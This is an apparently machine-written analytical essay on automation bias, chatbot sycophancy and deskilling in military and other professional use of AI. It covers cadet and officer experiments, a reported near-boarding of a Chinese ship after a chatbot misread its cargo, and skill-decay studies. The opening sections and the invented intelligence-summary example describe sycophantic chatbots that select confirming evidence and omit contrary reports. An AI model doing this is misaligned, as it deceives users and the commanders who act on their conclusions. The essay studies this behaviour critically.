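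The effects on confidence are large and clear, but the effects on discovery are less certain. The difference in discovery between the ordinary chatbot and the one that contradicted people only just reached statistical significance. The difference between the ordinary chatbot and the random list was much larger, at fivefold, but Batista and Griffiths had not listed it among their hypotheses beforehand. More people in the random group also left before giving a final rating. The game took about five minutes and nothing was at stake, so the percentages may not apply to an intelligence cell.

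Batista and Griffiths also explain mathematically why even a perfectly rational user would be misled. Suppose the user starts with evidence d₀ and assigns each hypothesis h the probability p(h | d₀). He picks one, h\*, and tells the chatbot. A neutral source would return new evidence drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic chatbot returns evidence drawn from p(d | h\*), the evidence he would expect to see if h\* were true. If he treats this as independent evidence and updates in the normal way, his belief after the reply is, on average, still p(h | d₀), the same as before he asked.

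An average can hide what happens to individuals, though. Imagine 100 analysts who each think a convoy has a 60 per cent chance of carrying ammunition and a 40 per cent chance of carrying food. Sixty of them keep asking the chatbot about ammunition, and 40 keep asking about food. Eventually the 60 are almost certain that it is ammunition and the 40 are almost certain that it is food, whatever is in the trucks, but the average belief in ammunition is still about 60 per cent.

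This makes sycophancy hard to catch by checking facts. In the game, each set of numbers that confirmed a wrong guess also obeyed the true rule. Similarly, an analyst could verify every report the chatbot cited and find them all accurate. To catch the sycophancy, the analyst would have to ask which reports the chatbot had left out.

### One intelligence summary

In an invented example, a captain has an hour to write the morning intelligence summary. Overnight, enemy engineers brought trucks loaded with steel sections to a river town. The captain assumes they will build a bridge for an attack, but nobody has verified this. The engineers have actually come to repair the town's road bridge, which a flood damaged last week. One report in the file mentions the flood, but she hasn't read it.

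| What the captain does | What the language model produces | Where the effect enters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence that the enemy is preparing to cross | Four accurate reports about trucks, steel, radio traffic and a patrol, without the one about the flood | Agreement with her hypothesis |
| Asks why the enemy would cross there | A clear paragraph about low banks and good roads, which could describe several other towns | Reasons that read well whether or not they are true |
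| Asks for a draft and corrects two map references | Sections on crossing sites, timing and the forces involved, but none on other explanations | A first draft that fixes the frame |
| Reads it through and sends it | "The enemy intends to cross", in the same style as the confirmed sightings | An error with no visible sign |

The captain checked some of the details, and all four reports were accurate. Her commander moved his artillery to the river because of an assumption that she had made before she opened the chatbot and that now looked like a finding. Her best chance to catch the mistake came before her first question, when she could still have asked what the trucks might be doing there.

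The Princeton experiment supports the first of these steps fairly directly. The Wharton experiments show that people accept wrong answers that come with an explanation, but they don't show how much the explanation contributes to that. Neither study tested what happens when people edit a draft or when a guess turns into a statement of fact, so the last two steps are plausible but unproven.

### The report about a Chinese ship

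On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which describes a case that resembles the captain's in several ways. In the spring, while the US was fighting Iran, its forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that the report was in the standard format, which decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The officers who received it had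 no obvious reason to share any doubts the analyst may have had about the chatbot's first answer.

Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. One source said that the intelligence report behind the operation "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong. The operation did not go ahead.

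The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific, where the underlying information came from, did not respond to CNN's questions, so the whole account depends on unnamed sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The published accounts don't identify the officials who caught the error or explain what made them look again. As TechRadar points out, nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

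The retellings of CNN's story also differ on the analyst's role. In the Indian Express version, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of classified intercepts and public information, while Hindustan Times writes that the chatbot combined them. This matters for training because in the first version the analyst had at least handled the material that could have exposed the error, while in the second he may never have seen some of it.

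The analyst might have checked the answer and made an honest mistake, so the incident isn't a proven case of automation bias. It still suggests that training only the people who use chatbots would be too narrow. The officers who planned the boarding had only a report in a familiar format and, as far as the published accounts show, didn't know that AI had helped write it until someone looked more closely.

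The late discovery also doesn't show that human review works reliably, because reports that nobody re-examines don't appear in the news as near misses. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, which would leave them less time to look at a manifest themselves.

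## What experiments with military personnel found

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far was a civilian. Soldiers might follow a machine more readily than civilians do, because they work under time pressure and are used to acting on information from others. They might also follow it less readily, because their mistakes can kill. Only a few experiments have tested military personnel, and the results seem to conflict. US cadets sometimes followed wrong advice, though less often than civilians. Israeli personnel trusted a machine less than a human, and Australian cadets seem to have ignored a machine's labels.

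### Friend or enemy aircraft

The best-documented of these experiments used a design first tested on civilians. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Kahn and colleagues later reused the design with cadets and describe it in their paper on that experiment.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. Ten scored rounds followed, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In each round they gave an answer and then usually received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This advice was right or wrong at random. The message described the adviser either as extensively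 tested and trained for the conditions or as still in testing and training. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

In the full sample, both the type of adviser and its description affected whether people changed their answers. They were especially likely to do so when they read that the adviser was well tested.

The curve in the title relates reliance to people's background in AI. Kahn and colleagues compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident, then more realistic as they learn more. The curve suggests a worrying possibility, that a one-day introduction to AI could make soldiers more likely to follow wrong advice. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course, so the curve can't be used to predict what a course would do.

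The curve also measures knowledge only loosely. Horowitz and Kahn's index gave 40% of the weight to experience of using AI, 40% to familiarity (such as having heard about AI in the news) and 20% to a two-question quiz. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions correctly. One question asked which types of AI exist and offered sets of terms such as "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning". Someone could know these terms without knowing when a system is likely to mislabel an aircraft.

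### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

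The error count includes only advice from the AI in the five easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer by comparing the picture with the guide. The study reports two pairs of figures for how often people followed wrong advice, and one pair is about double the other.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds scored, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times a participant changed his answer to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
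| Share of all scored rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower pair of rates appears to count every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. The higher pair comes from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and opinions about it. Whether the advice was right was set at random, so about half of it was wrong, and counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rate.

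The higher pair of figures is more useful to a trainer because it estimates how often someone who receives wrong advice will follow it. The estimate is about one time in 12 for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians. The lower pair depends heavily on how often the system errs. If a system were wrong once in 100 times, an officer who accepted every error would have a rate of only 1 per cent on that measure.

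The difference between the groups is statistically clear, with margins of error of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. But the cadets made only 20 errors in total, and each received on average about one piece of wrong AI advice in the easier rounds. A unit could use a test this short to compare groups, but not to decide whether a particular cadet is fit to review targets.

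### Did the cadets reject right advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms and that, in both, aversion was far more common than automation bias.

Those percentages are hard to accept as reported. The paper again divides by all 516 cadet rounds, though only about 258 of them can have contained correct advice. It counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which would mean cadets rejected such advice almost nine times in ten.

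More likely, the count includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the similar percentages don't show that cadets and civilians were equally willing to accept a correction. Kahn and colleagues warn that the measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

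This leaves the main result incomplete. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but so would a group that ignored all advice. To know whether the cadets judged the advice better or just ignored it, we would need to know how often the AI correctly contradicted a cadet and how often the cadet then changed his mind.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' training in its headline. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but write that they cannot prove it. They point out that West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI and made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

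The design can't prove that the training had an effect, because nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive it or go without it, or tested the same cadets before and after. West Point also selects its students, so they may already have differed from the civilians when they arrived.

The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into general use in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person had probably not learned much about AI by 2025. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI background scores must come from the greater exposure people had by then. The samples also differed in that 72 per cent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, who came from nine countries.

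The gap in practice scores is more troubling. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and civilians 52 per cent. There were only two possible answers, so the average civilian did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice that might be better than a guess, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

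The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, and practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Both results are evidence against skill as the explanation, but they aren't conclusive. Five pictures give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in skill.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that AI education was responsible. If knowing about AI protected the cadets, people with a stronger background in AI should have followed less wrong advice, but the model found no detectable link. The gap also remained after adjusting for AI background, so the index doesn't capture whatever made the cadets different. (The model looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn describe, in which reliance rises and then falls.)

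The cadets may simply have been more confident than the civilians. They changed their answers a little over half as often, and they were about as reluctant to change them for a human analyst as for the AI. Military education may well produce this kind of confidence, but it differs from the ability to judge AI advice because it would make officers resist correct advice as well as wrong advice.

One finding fits the training explanation better. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians' rates were nearly the same for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). An officer should give more weight to a better-tested system, and Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' doing so as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

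In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it did not help the cadets. They had no way to know this and behaved reasonably. But the same habit would make them vulnerable to a contractor who describes his product as extensively tested when it has never been tested on the terrain where they are about to fight.

The cadets' opinions of AI were also mixed, as they were more likely than the civilians to call it exciting and more likely to call it dangerous. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. The difference could reflect teaching about AI's limits, or three more years of using chatbots that produce false information.

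Even if training explains the gap, it may not help most armies soon. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy has years to educate its students, while a sergeant who is given a Maven account may get only an afternoon of training. A better test of the training would be to give half of a class the AI instruction before the aircraft task and the other half afterwards.

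### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The largest experiments, published by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky as *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and used the replica in two experiments. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants were to assess intelligence in simulated targeting decisions, some of it from AI and some from human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective, or less because they worried about its limits and about who would be accountable.

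On the whole, participants deferred less to AI than to people. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where collateral damage would be high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. By contrast, newspapers' intelligence sources alleged that analysts in Gaza approved AI recommendations after about 20 seconds, a claim discussed in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Kahn and colleagues think early reports of this kind are probably wrong.

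The finding of no automation bias means only that participants didn't trust the machine more than they trusted a human intelligence officer. They could still have trusted both too much. A participant who approved every strike from either source would be unfit to approve strikes, but would show no automation bias in this comparison.

The word "aversion" may also mislead, because participants who trusted the analysts more were right to do so if Israeli analysts identify targets better than the software does.

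The larger gap at high collateral damage could also arise without any special dislike of machines. Let p be the chance that a target is genuine, V the military value of hitting a genuine target, and C the harm a strike does to civilians whether or not the target is genuine. On this crude accounting, a strike is worthwhile only if pV > C, or p > C/V.

Suppose an officer thinks human analysts are right 92 per cent of the time and the system 85 per cent. If C is 0.3 of V, he approves strikes from both sources, because both figures are well above 30 per cent. If C is 0.9 of V, he approves the analyst's target and rejects the system's. His opinion of the system is the same in both cases, but it affects his decision only when civilians are at greater risk. Anyone who demands more certainty before a more harmful strike will behave in roughly this way, although no officer decides by formula and the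 law doesn't reduce proportionality to one.

Whether this officer needs training depends on how his trust in the system compares with its actual accuracy. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, he is rejecting good advice and needs to see its record. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, he already trusts it too much, even though he trusts it less than people.

### What more information did

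Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky also tested features meant to explain the system's recommendations. According to the abstract, these reduced the aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. Shereshevsky goes a little further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine.

Participants may have examined the details, found them convincing and rightly changed their minds. Or the details may have made the system look more competent without anyone examining them closely. Either would close the gap, but in the second case the details could also make people more willing to approve a strike on the wrong building. A trainer who wants to use explanations as a teaching aid would need to know how they affect people's acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations.

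Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations. The replica screen was more realistic than a drawing of an aircraft, and the sample was more than eight times as large as the one at West Point. But no lives depended on the participants' decisions, and no commander was waiting for an answer. Officers might be more careful when real lives are at stake, or less careful after reviewing 200 targets in one long night.

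### Australian cadets and the labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested advice placed on the picture itself, much like Maven's yellow boxes. The two experiments described above instead asked people to respond to a message about a target. In August and September 2024, the researchers showed filmed scenes to 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a course in military ethics.

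Each participant played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. He watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could fire by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. The area contained armed civilians as well as enemy fighters, so carrying a weapon did not in itself make someone a target. His orders allowed him to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

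In one series of clips, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels and some had wrong ones. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a real detection system, but the researchers added them themselves and chose which would be wrong.

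The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. This was true in both series, and with both the sharper and the more blurred versions of the film. Dobos and colleagues conclude that participants relied on their own eyes. They suggest this was because people tend to trust what they see over second-hand information, and because the briefing had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

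The published estimates suggest that cadets in the first series often misjudged what they saw, so ignoring the labels had a drawback even though it kept wrong labels from misleading them. If the estimates come from an ordinary logit model, which is common in this type of research, participants decided correctly in about 93 per cent of the sharper clips with a rifle but only about 29 per cent of those with a camera, which means they usually fired at the person holding the camera. A correct label could have prevented those shots, but it doesn't seem to have helped.

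The second series is less informative about the benefits of labels. By the same calculation, participants were right in about 95 per cent of the sharper clips, so correct labels could raise accuracy only slightly. Wrong labels could still have reduced accuracy, but there is no clear sign that they did.

With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. In the sharper clips of the second series, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have cut the odds of a right decision by about a quarter or more than tripled them, compared with the average clip. Dobos and colleagues say their result doesn't mean such labels will have no effect in battle.

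Dobos and colleagues think the warning in the briefing may have made participants dismiss all the labels. If so, it protected them from the wrong labels but also kept them from using the right ones. The experiment had no group without the warning, so it can't show whether this happened.

### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked more senior officers about their attitudes to AI that helps leaders with strategic decisions, such as what to do as a crisis escalates. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to find which ones change people's answers.

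Officers trusted such AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed the harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success. Officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI also trusted it more. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers at a staff college considered largely the same factors.

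Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim by some scholars that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers are selective about which AI they trust, but the students and pilots in the flight simulators did not always act on their own opinions of AI. An officer may sincerely say in a survey that he trusts only precise systems under human control, and still approve a bad recommendation when he is tired.

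Senior officers may also give the answers their profession expects. Lushenko notes that commanders set the norms for their subordinates, and that people sometimes trust a machine because they have seen others trust it. If a general regularly praises a new system, officers' survey answers may reflect loyalty to the general as much as confidence in the system.

Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner (2024), whom Lushenko also cites, found that civilians overtrusted AI in decisions to kill, the opposite of the Israeli result. High stakes, or at least imaginary ones, therefore don't reliably make people wary of a machine.

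### Why the results disagree

The researchers gave people different tasks and counted different things, so some of the disagreement is only apparent.

| | What participants had to go on | What the researchers counted | Could the advice be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A partly hidden aircraft, then a second opinion | Changes of answer | Yes, about half the time |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence from a machine or a human | Approval of a strike | The comparison was between sources |
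| Dobos and colleagues | A video, with or without labels | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | Yes, in some clips |
| Lushenko | A description of an AI system | Stated trust | There was no advice to follow |

The same officer could produce all four results. He might occasionally abandon a correct identification after getting a second opinion, prefer intelligence from a colleague to intelligence from a machine, ignore a label when he can see the man for himself, and say in a survey that his trust depends on human control.

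How much evidence people could see for themselves probably explains part of the remaining difference. The Australian gunner could watch the stranger directly for 20 seconds, and he ignored the labels. An officer asked to approve a strike based on someone else's intelligence has much less to look at, so the source matters more, and extra detail may too. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied only the amount of evidence.

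In the aircraft task, participants gave an answer before they received any advice, then saw that answer again before making their final choice. People tend to stand by decisions they have already made. An analyst using Maven normally sees the box and its label before he has formed a view, so the cadets' 8.3 per cent could underestimate how often he would accept a wrong label.

How stakes affect people depends on what the advice is. In the Israeli experiments, an officer who distrusted the machine would refuse to strike, which was also the safe choice for any civilians nearby, whereas on the Vincennes, rejecting the machine's identification was the deadly choice. If every recommendation in an experiment is to attack, researchers can't distinguish a cautious officer from one who distrusts machines, because both will refuse. Some recommendations would have to be to hold fire to separate the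 two.

The effect of time is the hardest to judge. The aircraft task allowed 7 or 10 seconds and the video clips lasted about 20 seconds, but more of the aircraft was hidden under the 7-second limit, so the effect of the shorter time can't be isolated. More importantly, every experiment was short. The cadets spent about 12 minutes on theirs, and the AI was wrong about half the time. No participant worked for a month with a system that was nearly always right, which is when people are expected to stop checking, according to research on attention.

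These experiments also gave soldiers no chance to make errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure them, because participants always answered before receiving any advice. In the Australian clips, the stranger walked into plain view whether or not he had a label.

Most of the participants also did not do this work every day. West Point and the Australian academy supplied students, and Lushenko surveyed officers at war colleges. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and officers in the middle or later part of their careers. These groups might be more or less prone to either error, so a trainer can't tell from the cadets' results whether a sergeant with ten years of looking at drone footage will accept too much of the software's advice or too little.

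## How skill and judgement erode, and how to keep them

The experiments with soldiers and cadets lasted minutes or hours, but an analyst may use the same software for years and become worse at checking it. He may lose the ability to tell two types of tank apart by their road wheels, which is an example of deskilling. A colleague who arrived after the software may never have learned the difference. Or the analyst may still know the difference but no longer look at the wheels, because he has lost the habit of judging for himself.

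A trainer has to know whether someone has lost a skill, never learned it, or lost the habit of using it. A refresher can restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned it needs the whole course. Neither will do much for someone who has lost the habit, because they will still look at the wheels when an examiner asks them to, and so pass the test.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

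*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem for operators of automated factories and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators need more skill than average when they take over, because something unusual is happening, but the machine has been doing the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

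Being out of practice also makes faults harder to diagnose. When a plant operator adjusts a control and gets an odd reading, he can't tell whether the plant has a fault or he misjudged the adjustment. Similarly, if an analyst disagrees with the AI's label but hasn't identified a launcher unaided for a year, he has good reason to think the mistake is his own.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people remember best what they use often, and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They soon forget theory taught in a classroom without practice. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants relied on skills the next generation of operators wouldn't have. The same could be true of Maven. If the analysts in a trial learned their trade on raw footage, the trial may make the system look safer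 than it will be in ten years, when their successors check its labels.

A person using decision support still makes each decision, so he may get more practice than the operator of an automated plant. How much more depends on whether confirming the AI's label for a vehicle uses the same skill as finding and identifying the vehicle himself. Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument and can't settle that, but later researchers have measured how automation affects pilots, doctors and programmers.

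### Which skills pilots lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental skills such as recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and recognising abnormal situations. American flying rules make a similar distinction. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but may fly on instruments only after a gap of six months or less.

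Casner and his co-authors studied pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. Only two ever practised with the autopilot and all the other flying aids switched off, yet the group's aircraft-handling skills were mostly intact.

Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots regularly practised navigating without the flight computer, and when the experimenters took it away, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

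The experimenters also disabled the warning system and introduced faults. When the altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

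About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps pilots lose their skills when they daydream instead of following what the computer is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots, and without earlier scores the researchers can't show that any particular pilot had got worse.

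An army could easily miss this loss. An analyst might still pan the camera and operate the menus perfectly but no longer be able to follow a convoy through three gaps in the footage, and a test of whether he can work the equipment would not reveal the problem.

In a 1998 meta-analysis of research on skill decay, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it. This finding is an average across many different tasks, so a unit can't use it to predict when its own analysts will fall below an acceptable standard. It also concerns skills people had stopped using, whereas an analyst who checks labels all day still gets some practice.

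Military writers also worry that automation erodes skill. HQDA G-1 & JSOU's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, a reading list from the US Army's personnel staff and the Joint Special Operations University, summarises two Air Force theses from 2025. Gates counts the loss of manual flying skills among the severe risks of automation and cites the crash of Air France 447, whose crew suddenly had to fly by hand after the airspeed data failed and the autopilot disconnected. Brode wants operators to train both with and without automation. Both theses offer arguments, and an accident doesn't show how fast a skill fades. The Army's research institute reviewed how well people retain motor skills in 1978, but judging AI advice depends more on the mental skills that pilots lost first.

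### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, much as Maven draws yellow boxes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

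The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, working unaided, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Given the margin of error, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

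On days with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which showed no sign of improvement over the months before the system was introduced. A hospital that compared those days only with days since then when the AI was off would conclude that the system had helped. Armies could make the same mistake if they wait until a system is in service before they test their analysts.

The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and the doctors may have hurried because they were busier. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could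 happen if chance had made those centres' autumn rates unusually high. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution for similar reasons. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

If the AI did cause the decline, loss of skill through disuse doesn't explain it well, because the doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, only about three months had passed, and they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such support become less motivated, less focused and feel less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. If they are right, the doctors' habits changed, and switching the system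 off every other day may not be enough to keep analysts sharp.

The study measured only whether doctors found things in a picture, so it is more relevant to an image analyst than to a commander weighing a strike. It also ended too early to show whether the decline would have continued or reversed.

### Skills that never form

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who were learning something new, unlike experienced pilots and doctors, who already had a skill to lose. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and so had no obvious interest in a result unfavourable to AI. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to do two tasks with Trio, a software library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot able to write the complete answer. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks,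 then took a quiz without AI.

According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, participants with the chatbot averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those who worked alone averaged 67. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The chatbot did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

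The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to solve them. If so, people who used the chatbot missed the experience that would have taught them to notice when it was wrong. The same could happen to a lieutenant whose first plans all come from a language model, because he would never discover for himself that, for example, a bridge won't carry his vehicles.

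Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the chatbot into six groups.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
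| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as those who had no chatbot. But people chose these methods themselves, the better programmers may have chosen the better methods, and the highest score comes from two people. These results are therefore weak evidence for letting trainees use AI as long as they ask it for explanations.

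A supervisor would have trouble telling these groups apart by looking at their work. The people in the first and last rows all got their code from the chatbot, and differed only in the questions they asked afterwards. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people offloaded less to language models when they got feedback about their own thinking, so training may be able to change such habits, although people who offload less don't necessarily learn more.

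*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also reports that coding agents, which do more of the work by themselves, raise productivity but harm understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better while using AI, but their later unaided ability is unchanged or lower, depending on how they used it. It adds that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

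Shen and Tamkin quizzed people right after the tasks, when they had worked with the library for at most 35 minutes. The quiz measured how much people learned that day, not whether the chatbot group would have caught up in a month. Officers learn to plan over years, from colleagues and their own mistakes as well as from software. The experiment is a good reason to test what lieutenants learn with AI, but its results can't be used to predict how much worse their plans will be.

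### Moral deskilling

Some writers fear that officers will lose the ability to judge what is right. This worry is called moral deskilling and is associated with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply it to military staffs in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They take their argument from Aristotle.

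Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, comes from experience and reflection in the same way. Ringquist and Thompson add that deferring to a machine is also something people practise. An officer who approves a recommended strike without thinking about the families next door gets a little more used to not thinking about them. This happens even if the recommendation was right, so better software would not solve the problem. It could make it worse by giving him fewer reasons to stop and think. (They also say that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence, so they aren't recommending that anyone switch the software off.)

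Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar case about tactical judgement. They argue that *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, develops through repeated practice of independent judgement.

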